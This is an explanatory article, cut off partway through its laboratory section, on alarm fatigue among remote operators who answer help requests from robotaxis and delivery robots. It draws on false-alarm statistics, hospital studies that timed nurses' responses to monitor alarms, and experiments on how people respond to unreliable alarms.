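# Alarm fatigue among remote operators who answer robots' requests for help

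## Help requests, false alarms and the three ways a response can fail

Alarm fatigue is a reduced response to alarms in people who have been exposed to many of them, whether those alarms were false, trivial or merely numerous. It has been a known problem in hospitals for decades, and it may also affect a newer group, the remote operators of robots. These operators work away from the robot and answer its requests by giving advice, confirming a choice or taking control. Robotaxis, driverless trucks, delivery robots and rescue robots send help requests, which are messages from the robot, or from software monitoring it, asking a remote operator to look, answer or act.

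Companies give remote operators different amounts of control. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's specialists can advise its driverless trucks but cannot steer them. Tesla, in its own letter to Markey, said it allows operators to drive a stuck robotaxi as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles per hour.

The companies say that many of these requests need little or no human help. It is still unclear whether a long run of them makes operators slower, less careful or less trusting when a real emergency arrives. Few studies have measured this directly in working robot operators, and most of the evidence comes from hospital wards, laboratory tasks and control rooms.

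### One request, step by step

*Fleet response* (2024), Waymo's public explanation of its remote staff, gives the example of a robotaxi approaching roadworks where the cones stand in an unusual pattern. The cones might close a lane or only shift it, so the driving software sends remote staff a question about which lane they close. Waymo's letter to Markey explains that the car sends requests in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed".

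The question goes to a pool of agents, where software matches it with a free agent certified for that type of task. Tesla's operators instead watch a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle only when software assigns it to them. In *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a fleet manager ranks the vehicles' requests and forwards the driving tasks to a remote operator. Triage means ranking requests by urgency so that the most serious are answered first.

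According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle, so the chosen agent is seeing this car's situation for the first time. The agent sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose. The agent then marks the closed lane. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad, but the whole exchange takes seconds on average, so most of the delay comes from waiting and from the time the agent takes to respond.

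While it waits for an answer, the car keeps trying to resolve the situation itself, and it usually does so before the answer arrives. If the answer does arrive in time, the software checks it against the current scene and may reject or postpone it. In one case Waymo describes, the car held back from a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The agent then returns to the pool. Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a request looks like many earlier ones.

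If no one answers, the fallback depends on the machine. Aurora's trucks should carry out a safe manoeuvre by themselves, such as pulling off the freeway. In many situations, this protects the truck and the traffic around it when an operator is slow to respond. It helps less when the robot has stopped somewhere dangerous or the manoeuvre itself is dangerous.

### False, trivial and emergency requests

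A false request reports a condition that does not exist. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule of the kind many robots use. Under this rule, a tunnel-exploring robot reports that it is stuck if it has moved less than 4 centimetres in more than 12 seconds. A delivery robot with the same rule would send a false request while waiting 15 seconds for a gap in traffic.

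A trivial request reports something real that needs no human action, including any problem the robot resolves before anyone answers. Hospitals call the equivalent a non-actionable alarm. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent answers. Kyle Vogt, chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, gave a similar account in 2023. Teslarati quotes him as saying that the cars settled many sessions "before the human even looks at things", because Cruise had them call before they were certain of needing help. Many other sessions were quick confirmations that the car could proceed. Nobody outside the companies can put a figure on this. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that all seven companies his staff asked refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

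A late or wrong answer to an emergency request can lead to injury, serious damage or a blocked rescue. On 15 January 2026, a Coco Robotics delivery robot reportedly stalled on a railway crossing in Miami, sat there for about 15 minutes and was destroyed by a train (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1440*, 2026). Nobody was hurt, but Patronis (2026), a member of Congress writing to the federal accident investigators, noted that the robot was small next to a passenger train and that a larger machine could have made the collision far worse. A request from a robot in that position is an emergency request, even though for the first ten minutes it would look much like any other report of a stalled robot.

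Alarm fatigue can matter only when an operator has time to make a difference, and some emergencies leave too little. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman points out that the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian had sent a crash alert to its remote centre, but began to pull over without waiting for a reply, with the pedestrian still underneath. Even an alert operator with an empty queue could not have prevented that movement.

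### Four outcomes and one threshold

A detector that must choose between alarm and silence has four possible outcomes. It can sound an alarm for a real problem (a hit), stay silent during a real problem (a miss), sound an alarm without a problem (a false alarm), or stay silent when all is well (a correct silence). Correct silence is by far the most common outcome in a working fleet, and it goes unnoticed. False alarms wear down compliance, the operator's habit of acting when an alarm sounds, while misses wear down reliance, the habit of trusting that nothing is wrong while no alarm sounds. Experiments with drone operators and air traffic controllers have tried to separate the two.

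Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless situations, but the two ranges overlap. A robot that has stood still for 8 seconds may be stuck or may be waiting. If the limit were cut from 12 seconds to 6, the detector would find stuck robots sooner, including some it would otherwise find too late, but it would also report more robots that are only waiting. Raising the limit would do the reverse. Changing only the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error by increasing the other.

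Catching more of a robot's failures can mean many more false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) monitored robots for two warning signs, unfamiliar camera images and highly uncertain planned movements. Over five tasks, and with one method of setting the thresholds, an alarm that required both signs caught 91% of failed runs but also went off in 35% of successful ones. An alarm that required only one sign caught every failure but went off in 95% of successful runs. Römer and colleagues still see a use for the more sensitive version where a failure could endanger people. Makers of hospital monitors reason the same way. Ruskin and Bliss (2019) write in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety* that manufacturers deliberately set sensitivity high so that no true event is missed, and that as a result most alarms have little predictive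 value.

A poor detector can produce many false alarms and also miss many failures, and improving it can reduce both errors. *MOON* (2026), on robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings, reports one test in which false alarms occurred in 13.0% of successful runs, against a target of 10%, and 43.7% of failures were missed.

### Why most urgent flags are wrong

The share of an operator's alarms that are false depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all situations that are real emergencies, whether or not they trigger an alarm.

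Take a fleet whose robots make 1,000 unplanned stops, 2 of which are emergencies. The software puts an "urgent" flag on 95% of emergencies and, wrongly, on 5% of the other stops. All these figures are illustrative. On average the flag marks 1.9 of the 2 emergencies and 49.9 of the 998 ordinary stops, about 52 in all. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 1.9 divided by 51.8, or 3.7%. Medical papers call the same quantity positive predictive value. In general, with base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f:

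precision = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

The detector thus has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary stops, but the operator sees only the flagged stops, and 96% of those flags are false.

Even if the flag caught both emergencies every time, precision would rise only to 3.9%. To make half of the flags real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.2%. The flag is still useful, because a marked stop has about a 1 in 27 chance of being an emergency, compared with roughly 1 in 9,500 for an unmarked stop. A sensible operator would therefore look at the marked stop first.

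Detectors of about this quality exist. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, compared with 95% and 6% for another method. Nearly half of the test runs were failures (77, against 88 successes), so about 97% of the alarms were real. In the imaginary fleet, with 2 emergencies in 1,000 stops, only about 6% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Even that assumes the false-alarm rate stays at 3% outside the laboratory, which is generous. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set one type of monitor to a false-alarm rate of 5% on validation runs and measured 26.5% on new ones.

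### Three reasons for a late or wrong answer

If one of the two emergencies reaches an operator and the answer comes a minute late, there are at least three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

The operator may have learned to distrust the source. This is the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond to an alarm more slowly, less often or less carefully because earlier alarms from the same source were false. Ruskin and Bliss cite Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book, *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms*, for the idea. The effect depends on the source's record, so even ten requests a day could produce it if nine were false.

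The number of signals may have dulled the operator's attention, even if none of them were false. EBSCO's *Alarm Fatigue* traces the study of this problem to a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the safety of medical equipment. The report covered machines that warmed patients with hypothermia, which had blinking lights both for normal running and for a risk of burns. Because something was always blinking, nurses stopped noticing the burn warnings, even though the lights were accurate. Later hospital safety work made the term "alarm fatigue" familiar, and by April 2013 alarm problems had appeared in ECRI Institute's list of the top ten health technology hazards every year since 2010.

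A response can also fail because of overload, when requests arrive faster than operators can handle them and answers are late however alert the operators are. This can happen without a history of false alarms, even in the first hour of an operator's first shift, if many robots stop at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and cuts the number of available robotaxis when necessary. That addresses overload, but it would not help an operator who no longer believes the robots' requests.

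Here, alarm fatigue among robot operators includes the cry-wolf effect and desensitisation from the number of alarms, but not overload. Hospital definitions are looser. Ruskin and Bliss define alarm fatigue by its result, a longer response time or a lower response rate after excessive alarms, but a nurse held up at another bed could also respond late or miss alarms. Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, define it as desensitisation from many repeated or simultaneous alarms, and they mention loss of trust separately.

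To tell the causes apart, a log should record when the robot sent the request, when it appeared on an operator's screen and when the operator first acted, rather than a single response time. A long wait before the request appears on a screen suggests overload. If the operator is slow to act with nothing else in the queue, overload is not a good explanation. Distinguishing distrust from dulling then requires changing the requests.

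| Cause | What drives it | Response when the queue is empty | Change that should restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cry-wolf effect | Share of earlier requests that were false | Still slow or careless | Fewer false requests, with the total number held constant |
| Dulling by volume | Number of requests, true or false | Still slow or careless | Fewer requests, with the share of false ones held constant |
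| Overload | Requests arriving faster than operators can clear them | Prompt | More operators, or fewer requests at the same moment |

These failures will be harder to separate in real control rooms. Ruskin and Bliss report that the cry-wolf effect is more likely under high workload, so overload can bring out distrust that didn't show on quiet days. Distrust can also add to overload, because operators who put off requests they distrust lengthen the queue. Trivial requests are true, so they give operators no reason to think the robot reports falsely, but operators do learn from them that it usually manages alone. An operator who waits a few seconds to see whether the car resolves the problem itself may be bored or may be making a good prediction, and the logged response time would be the same in either case.

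Research on remote driving has so far focused more on workload than on fatigue. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compares ways of guiding automated vehicles past roadworks, finds that one operator can handle several requests in parallel within certain limits. Its data come from operators who were alert and refreshed, whereas specialists at Aurora, for example, work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks.

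Some errors have none of the three causes. When a Coco delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter, a company executive blamed dull light, which hid the glass from the sensors, and an operator's decision to steer through the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*. The operator may simply have misjudged the situation. Calling such a case alarm fatigue should require some sign that earlier requests had changed how the operator behaved.

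### Sensible for the operator, dangerous for the system

An operator who discounts the urgent flag in the imaginary fleet is being reasonable, since dismissing every flag would be correct about 50 times in 52. Acting on a flag makes sense when its precision multiplied by the harm that a prompt answer prevents exceeds the chance of a false flag multiplied by the loss from a needless response. At a precision of 3.7%, the harm prevented has to be at least 26 times the loss from a needless response.

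Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated a similar trade-off for simulated robot arms, with no human operators involved. Each alarm stopped the robot and restarted its task. Even with an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately, the needless restarts outweighed the benefit of stopping once false alarms occurred on more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. Failures made up 11 to 14% of runs in those tests. Where failures are rarer, the limit on false alarms is lower, unless each failure also carries a larger penalty. When the alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full restart, the extra penalty fell by a factor of between 3 and 13, though in the main tests no monitor was clearly better than doing nothing. This suggests that in a control room, an alarm too unreliable to justify taking over a robot can still justify a five-second look at its camera.

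A missed emergency, such as a pedestrian under a car or a robot on a railway line, does thousands of times more harm than an unnecessary check, so the operator ought to check every flag. But every check takes time and leaves other robots waiting, and the operator would go through most shifts without seeing a real emergency.

Losses at the detector and the operator also multiply. Suppose operators respond promptly to 60% of urgent flags and cannot tell real ones from false ones before opening them. If the detector catches 95% of emergencies, only 57% of emergencies get a prompt response. An engineer who studies only the detector might lower its threshold to catch more of the missing 5%. Suppose it then flags 99% of emergencies and 15% of ordinary stops. Operators now receive about 152 flags instead of 52, and only about 1 in 77 is real. If they respond promptly to 50% of flags instead of 60%,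 the share of emergencies that get a prompt response falls from 57% to just under 50%.

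## Hospital monitors, where alarm fatigue was first measured

Few researchers have timed robot operators, but hospital researchers have counted millions of alarms and filmed nurses answering them. None of the people they studied supervised robots, so applying the findings to remote operators is an inference, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the death that brought alarm fatigue into the American press in 2010. The patient's monitor gave several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators said alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

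### Two and a half million alarms in 31 days

Drew and colleagues collected every alarm from the bedside monitors of five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, because the hospital reserved sound for alarms it considered clinically important. Even so, 381,560 alarms were audible, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. For a nurse with two patients, that is about one every four minutes.

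Four nurse researchers then checked 12,671 of the audible alarms, which covered six kinds of arrhythmia, or abnormal heart rhythm. They compared each alarm with seven electrical recordings of the heart and, where necessary, blood pressure or oxygen readings, and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for one unusually slow rhythm. Movement caused some false alarms, because a patient brushing their teeth can produce a trace that looks like a lethal rhythm on six of the seven recordings.

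A few patients accounted for a large share of the alarms. One, whose heart signal was weak in most of the recordings, produced 5,725 of the checked alarms, or 45%. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too. Another patient had a heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the alarm limit of 130, and a persistent irregular rhythm that triggered a separate alarm. Together these set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the rhythm alarm for that patient, but nobody did. In a robot fleet, one faulty sensor could in principle flood the queue in the same way.

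Many of the true alarms were trivial. Of the monitors' 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, 502 were true. One patient accounted for 334 of these, and an implanted device ended each of those episodes automatically. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

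The monitor's ranking of urgency may be little help in finding such cases. In a review of 30 patients' alarms, published in *Alarms Research*, a collection from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), only 34% of "critical" alarms were true, compared with 63% of the less urgent "high priority" alarms. Low base rates would produce this pattern, since the worst events are also the rarest. Nurses who learned from experience would come to trust "critical" alarms less than "high priority" ones.

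These counts measure nurses' exposure to alarms. To find out whether that exposure slows nurses down when a patient is in danger, researchers have to time their responses.

### Nurses on video

Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed nurses responding to alarms at a children's hospital in Philadelphia. They mounted up to six small cameras in a patient's room for up to six hours at a time and collected 210 hours of video covering 40 children and 36 nurses. Half the children were in intensive care with heart or lung failure, and the other half were on a general ward.

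An alarm was actionable if it correctly described the child's condition and led staff to treat the child or consult a colleague at the bedside, or should have done so but staff missed or misread it. Every other alarm was non-actionable, whether the cause was a slipping sensor or a real but harmless dip in oxygen. Research assistants judged the alarms from the video and monitor data, and a physician checked their judgements. Among alarms about the children's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

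Bonafide and colleagues timed responses only to potentially critical types of alarm that began when no clinician was in the room. Response time ran from the start of the alarm until the nurse entered the room or looked in through a door or window. For each alarm they timed, the researchers counted the same child's non-actionable alarms over the previous two hours.

| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Half answered within (minutes) | Three-quarters answered within (minutes) | Response time estimated by statistical model (minutes) |
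|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| General ward | 0–29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| General ward | 30–79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| General ward | 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The estimated times rise at each step, although the difference between the middle and highest groups could be chance in both units. In the noisiest group on the ward, nurses answered half of the alarms within 8.3 minutes, which is faster than in the two quieter groups, but they took almost an hour or longer to answer a quarter of them. They answered many alarms as promptly as before and left others for a very long time, rather than slowing a little on every alarm. An average response time would hide this pattern, which matters because the long waits cause the harm in an emergency. The group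 contains only 58 alarms, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

The two units also produced different kinds of useless alarms. In intensive care, about three-quarters of all alarms were accurate, so most of the non-actionable ones were real but trivial. On the ward, 61% of all alarms were inaccurate, so most of the non-actionable ones were false. Estimated response time roughly tripled between the lowest and highest groups in intensive care but only doubled on the ward, the opposite of what we would expect if only false alarms wore nurses down. The units are too different for this to be a test, but the result doesn't support the idea that accurate requests are harmless.

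Bonafide and colleagues described their result only as an association. They had sought out nurses whose patients' monitors were alarming most, and they had too few nurses to adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse may have responded late because another child needed help, which would be overload. Distrust and dulling are also hard to separate, because more non-actionable alarms exposed the nurse to more noise and gave her more reason to doubt the monitor.

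The same group then ran a larger study that did adjust for such factors. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the team filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond overall, but 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal arrhythmia. They took 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They were slower when a family member was in the room, presumably because someone was already watching the child.

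This is better evidence than the first study on whether two hours of frequent alarms slow a nurse down, and it suggests they have little or no effect. It doesn't show what years of alarms do. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded in 4.4 minutes, against 8.8 for the rest, as expected if nurses gradually learn to discount alarms. But new nurses may also be more anxious, or worse at telling which alarms can wait. Nurses also responded faster when the child had earlier had an alarm that needed intervention, taking 5.5 minutes rather than 10.7. That looks like the cry-wolf effect in reverse, where nurses respond faster to a source that has recently been right.

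*How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. The hospital interprets this as a sign that its nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. They may well have been, but there were only 50 such alarms, and the definition of "actionable" may favour alarms that got a fast response. If a child's oxygen drops and recovers before a nurse arrives, the nurse has nothing to treat and the alarm is likely to count as non-actionable. The same alarm would have counted as actionable if the nurse had arrived in 30 seconds and adjusted the oxygen supply.

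### How nurses decide what can wait

In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied which features of an alarm or patient bring a nurse to the bedside. They worked in a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each infant had a private room and every critical alarm also went to the nurse's handheld device. Cameras facing the doors of ten infants' rooms recorded for 2,369 hours, during which 5,451 critical alarms occurred. They counted an alarm as answered if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds.

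A nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. Nurses responded to only 26% of the rest, which were in the monitor's most serious category, but most alarms ended before anyone could have reached the infant. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds, and nurses who came took a median of 55 seconds to arrive. Similarly, a robotaxi often resolves its own request before an agent answers.

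Nurses seem to have used that fact. The odds of a response rose by 15% for every additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, the odds were also about one and a half times as high for slow-heart-rate alarms and about a third as high for ventilator alarms.

The infant's condition made a larger difference than either. Nurses were much less likely than average to respond to one infant with chronic lung disease, who had 1,573 alarms, and much more likely to respond to an infant with a bloodstream infection, who had 517. The number of alarms alone can't explain this, because nurses were also more responsive than average to an infant with 1,284 alarms and less responsive to one with 75. Nurses appear to have responded according to how much danger each infant was in, though ten infants are too few to be sure.

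Nurses' own reports fit this. The 56 who answered Joshi and colleagues' questionnaire generally did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle, and they used what they knew of the infant's background to decide whether to go. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses failed to respond to nearly 70% of alarms in pediatric unit* describes a study in which observers followed nine nurses for 61 hours. The nurses decided that 67% of the alarms needed no response, most often because the situation was reassuring, such as when a medical team was already with the child, though the headline makes this sound like negligence. One of the Taiwanese nurses whom Lu and colleagues interviewed admitted to sometimes ignoring an alarm that rang too often and resetting its limits later. If it kept ringing outside the new limits, the nurse took that as a sign that something might be wrong.

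All of these judgements depend on knowing the patient. A remote operator from a shared pool, like Waymo's agents, may never have dealt with the robot before and has no colleague beside it. The operator may learn to ignore requests as often as a nurse ignores alarms, but with less information for deciding which ones to ignore.

### Watching hearts from another building

Telemetry is the closest that hospitals come to remote robot operation. A patient on an ordinary ward wears electrodes that send heart signals to a screen elsewhere, where a nurse or technician, often called a monitor watcher, watches many patients' signals. In a survey cited in *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (2017), 47% of 3,744 respondents worked in hospitals that used monitor watchers. Some watchers sit on the same ward as the patients, and others work in a central room off the ward. One watcher may have from 16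 to 72 patients, according to Veeva's *Effect of Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

Watchers are only partly comparable to remote operators. They look at the screens continuously, whereas Waymo's agents see a car only when it asks for help. Watchers also can't treat patients themselves and have to get a nurse to act, while a remote operator can often solve the robot's problem directly.

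The number of patients being watched can itself affect response time. *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) reports a randomised laboratory trial in which Segall and colleagues gave 42 remote technicians and nurses different numbers of patients to watch and timed their responses to a simulated cardiac arrest. Those watching more than 40 patients were significantly slower to identify a serious arrhythmia. Because the trial varied the load, its result is better evidence about overload and divided attention than about distrust.

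Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, moved this work to a separate site that covered its main campus and three regional hospitals. Daniel Cantillon and colleagues published the results of the first 13 months in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, and Cleveland Clinic's *Centralized Cardiac Telemetry Monitoring Slashes Alarm Fatigue, Saves Lives* summarises them. The technicians, some of them former paramedics, monitored 99,048 non-critically ill patients. Each technician watched up to 48 patients at a time, according to a Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

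Technicians dismissed unimportant alarms themselves and asked staff on site to act when they thought a patient needed it, as The Hospitalist describes. They still sent 410,534 notifications to 61 nursing units, or about 17 per unit per day. Around 42% of these concerned problems such as failed leads and interrupted signals, according to *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring*. These were not all noise, because nobody can monitor the heart of a patient whose electrode has come off. A robot that has lost its camera link poses the same difficulty, because the fault may be trivial but the operator can no longer see whether anything else is wrong.

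Hospital emergency teams attended 3,243 patients during the study. In 979 of these cases, the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour. Technicians in the remote unit had detected the problem and accurately notified staff in 772 of those cases (79%).

In the most alarming cases, the technicians could bypass the ward and call an emergency team directly. They did so for 105 patients, of whom 27 then had a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and the teams restored circulation in 25 of those 27. About one direct call in four was therefore followed by an arrest, a far higher precision than any bedside monitor achieves for events that serious. Cantillon compared the 93% success rate with a national survival rate of about 24% after arrests in hospital. That comparison is too generous, because patients can regain circulation and still die, and because a technician had already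 recognised that these 27 patients were in trouble.

Total arrests barely changed, from 126 in the previous 13 months to 122, while the number of patients on monitors each week fell by 15.5%. The clinic had also begun requiring doctors to give a standard reason for putting a patient on telemetry, so nobody can say how much of the result came from the remote unit rather than from monitoring fewer people. Sumeet Chugh, a cardiologist outside the study, told Reuters that proving a benefit would require randomly assigning patients to on-site or off-site monitoring.

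The clinic claims in its headline that the unit "slashes" alarm fatigue, but the results it lists are counts of patients, notifications and arrests, not response times. Filtering also shifts the stream of alarms from the nurses to the technicians, and McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, list errors from fatigue or inattention among the drawbacks of remote triage. Cleveland Clinic has since doubled the number of patients per technician and reports better outcomes, according to The Hospitalist. Even the earlier maximum of 48 patients was above the 40 at which Segall and colleagues found delays.

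### Wider limits, short delays and quicker checks

The simplest remedy is to monitor fewer people. In a study cited in *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring*, telemetry produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour but changed the treatment of only 0.2% of low-risk patients with chest pain. *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association Guidelines* (2026) tested a tighter policy across ten hospitals by building the Association's criteria into the electronic order form. It compared 117,814 hospital stays before the change with 49,006 afterwards. Telemetry use fell significantly, and patients' outcomes, including deaths and length of stay, did not change significantly. The study had no parallel control group, but its size makes a large hidden harm unlikely.

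Hospitals can also widen alarm limits. One analysis in AAMI's collection replayed past alarms and found that raising the upper heart rate limit from 120 to 130 beats a minute would have removed more than half of the heart rate alarms. Because the analysis used past data, it could not measure how nurses would have behaved without those alarms.

A short delay before the alarm sounds gives a brief problem time to pass. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 94% of oxygen alarms were the less urgent kind, and two-thirds of those stopped without anyone silencing them, although a nurse may have helped some of the infants in the meantime. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which a 15-second delay cut oxygen alarms by about 50% and a 19-second delay by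 about 70%.

Whether a delay is safe depends on how fast the harm develops. Drew and colleagues looked at alarms for a change in the heart trace that can indicate a poor blood supply. Doctors count the change as significant only if it lasts at least a minute, and 91% of these alarms were shorter. A one-minute delay would therefore have removed that 91% without suppressing any alarm that met the definition.

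Delaying an alarm is riskier for premature infants. In Joshi and colleagues' unit, the critical oxygen alarm already had a 10-second delay, and three-quarters of the alarms that sounded with no nurse in the room then lasted 22 seconds or less, so another 22 seconds of delay would have silenced most of them. But research that Joshi and colleagues cite links low-oxygen episodes of more than 60 seconds in the most premature infants to death and disability, and the combined 32-second delay would take up more than half of that minute before a nurse knew. Delaying a robot's help request involves the same trade-off, and the acceptable delay is far shorter for a robot on a railway crossing than for one outside a café.

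Yousefinya and colleagues tried training instead. Staff in an Iranian intensive care unit attended workshops on placing electrodes, setting limits and using delays, and observers recorded alarms for 100 hours before and 100 hours after. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%. Nurses may have responded more because fewer alarms were false, but they also had a quarter fewer alarms to answer, and the workshops had just told them that answering alarms was important. True alarms nearly doubled, from 142 to 267, which suggests that the patients or the monitor settings differed between the two periods.

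McFarlane and colleagues left the alarms in place and made them easier to check. They argue that a nurse who hears an alarm often has to work out whose patient it concerns, stop another task and walk to the room to learn what it means. At the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues made their first videos, alarm texts to nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". McFarlane's team built a wearable aid, based on methods from US Navy combat systems, that brought the alarm information to the nurse. With the aid, the median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes.

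Sixteen nurses took part in a simulated 20-bed unit, four at a time, each looking after five simulated patients. Every nurse worked both with and without the aid. The lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors. A simulation this small can't show what would happen after six months of ordinary hospital shifts, but the result suggests that some of the delay people attribute to fatigue comes from having to find out what an alarm is about. Robot operators may gain less from such an aid, since a request to a Waymo agent already arrives with live video.

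### Measuring fatigue by questionnaire

Much research on alarm fatigue relies on asking nurses how they feel and does not time their responses. Ali and Alharbi (2024), in *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, gave 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia a questionnaire with 13 statements about their reactions to alarms. They classed 62.5% as having a medium level of fatigue and 8.3% as having a high level, and 56% of the nurses said false alarms had reduced their trust. Fatigue scores were higher among nurses who reported a larger share of non-actionable alarms. But each nurse supplied both figures on the same form, and a nurse who is fed up with alarms may well give a higher estimate of how many are non-actionable. The study also recruited nurses who had already had problems with alarm sounds.

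Such scores may reflect annoyance, which matters for staff but is different from missing an emergency. They also do not reliably rise with exposure. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital with a 27-item questionnaire. It found no significant difference in scores between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, although with so few nurses it could have missed a modest difference.

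More recent work has not resolved the problem. A November 2026 review, *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, examines how much alarms affect nurses rather than what happens to patients. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* states that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence for exactly how it relates to the number of alarms. Most researchers still accept that more alarms probably mean more fatigue.

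Response times are closer to what matters, but a slow response can mean that a nurse is tired, busy, or correctly judging that the alarm can wait. Simulating an emergency removes some of this ambiguity because the researcher knows the nurse should come at once. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) used simulated arrhythmias to test central monitoring in working hospital units. Nurses responded more slowly when they felt their workload was higher. Experience made no difference, unlike in the study that filmed nurses in Philadelphia. Segall and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate these factors from everything else happening on the wards. A robot company could run a similar test more easily by slipping a recorded emergency into an operator's queue after a quiet hour and again after an hour of trivial requests.

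## False-alarm experiments with drone operators and air traffic controllers

Laboratory experimenters decide beforehand which alarms matter, while hospital researchers have to judge this afterwards. Experimenters can also give two groups the same work and change only how often the alarm is right. Most participants in such experiments have been students, some flying simulated drones. None of the groups described here were working remote operators, though flying a drone from a screen is closer to that job than anything on a hospital ward.

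Participants in these experiments usually do two tasks at once. The main task, such as holding a cursor on a target with a joystick, takes up most of their attention. An alarm supports the other task. The experimenter sets the alarm's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate, and so knows its precision. The experimenter measures the share of alarms people answer, how fast they answer and how well they keep up the main task. Without a main task, people could check every alarm without neglecting other work and would have little reason to ignore any.

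### Answering alarms in proportion

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, a habit called probability matching, so they answered about three in four when three in four were real. The other 10% or so answered every alarm when the share of real alarms was high or none when it was low.

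Four later experiments with 256 people, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), suggest that averages can exaggerate how common matching is. Students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while about six containers a minute went through a quality check. When a red light marked a container as faulty, they had five seconds to send it for rework or let it pass. Alarm precision ranged from 10% to 90% across five groups. Everyone practised on 100 containers and then saw the alarm's true record, so they knew how precise it was.

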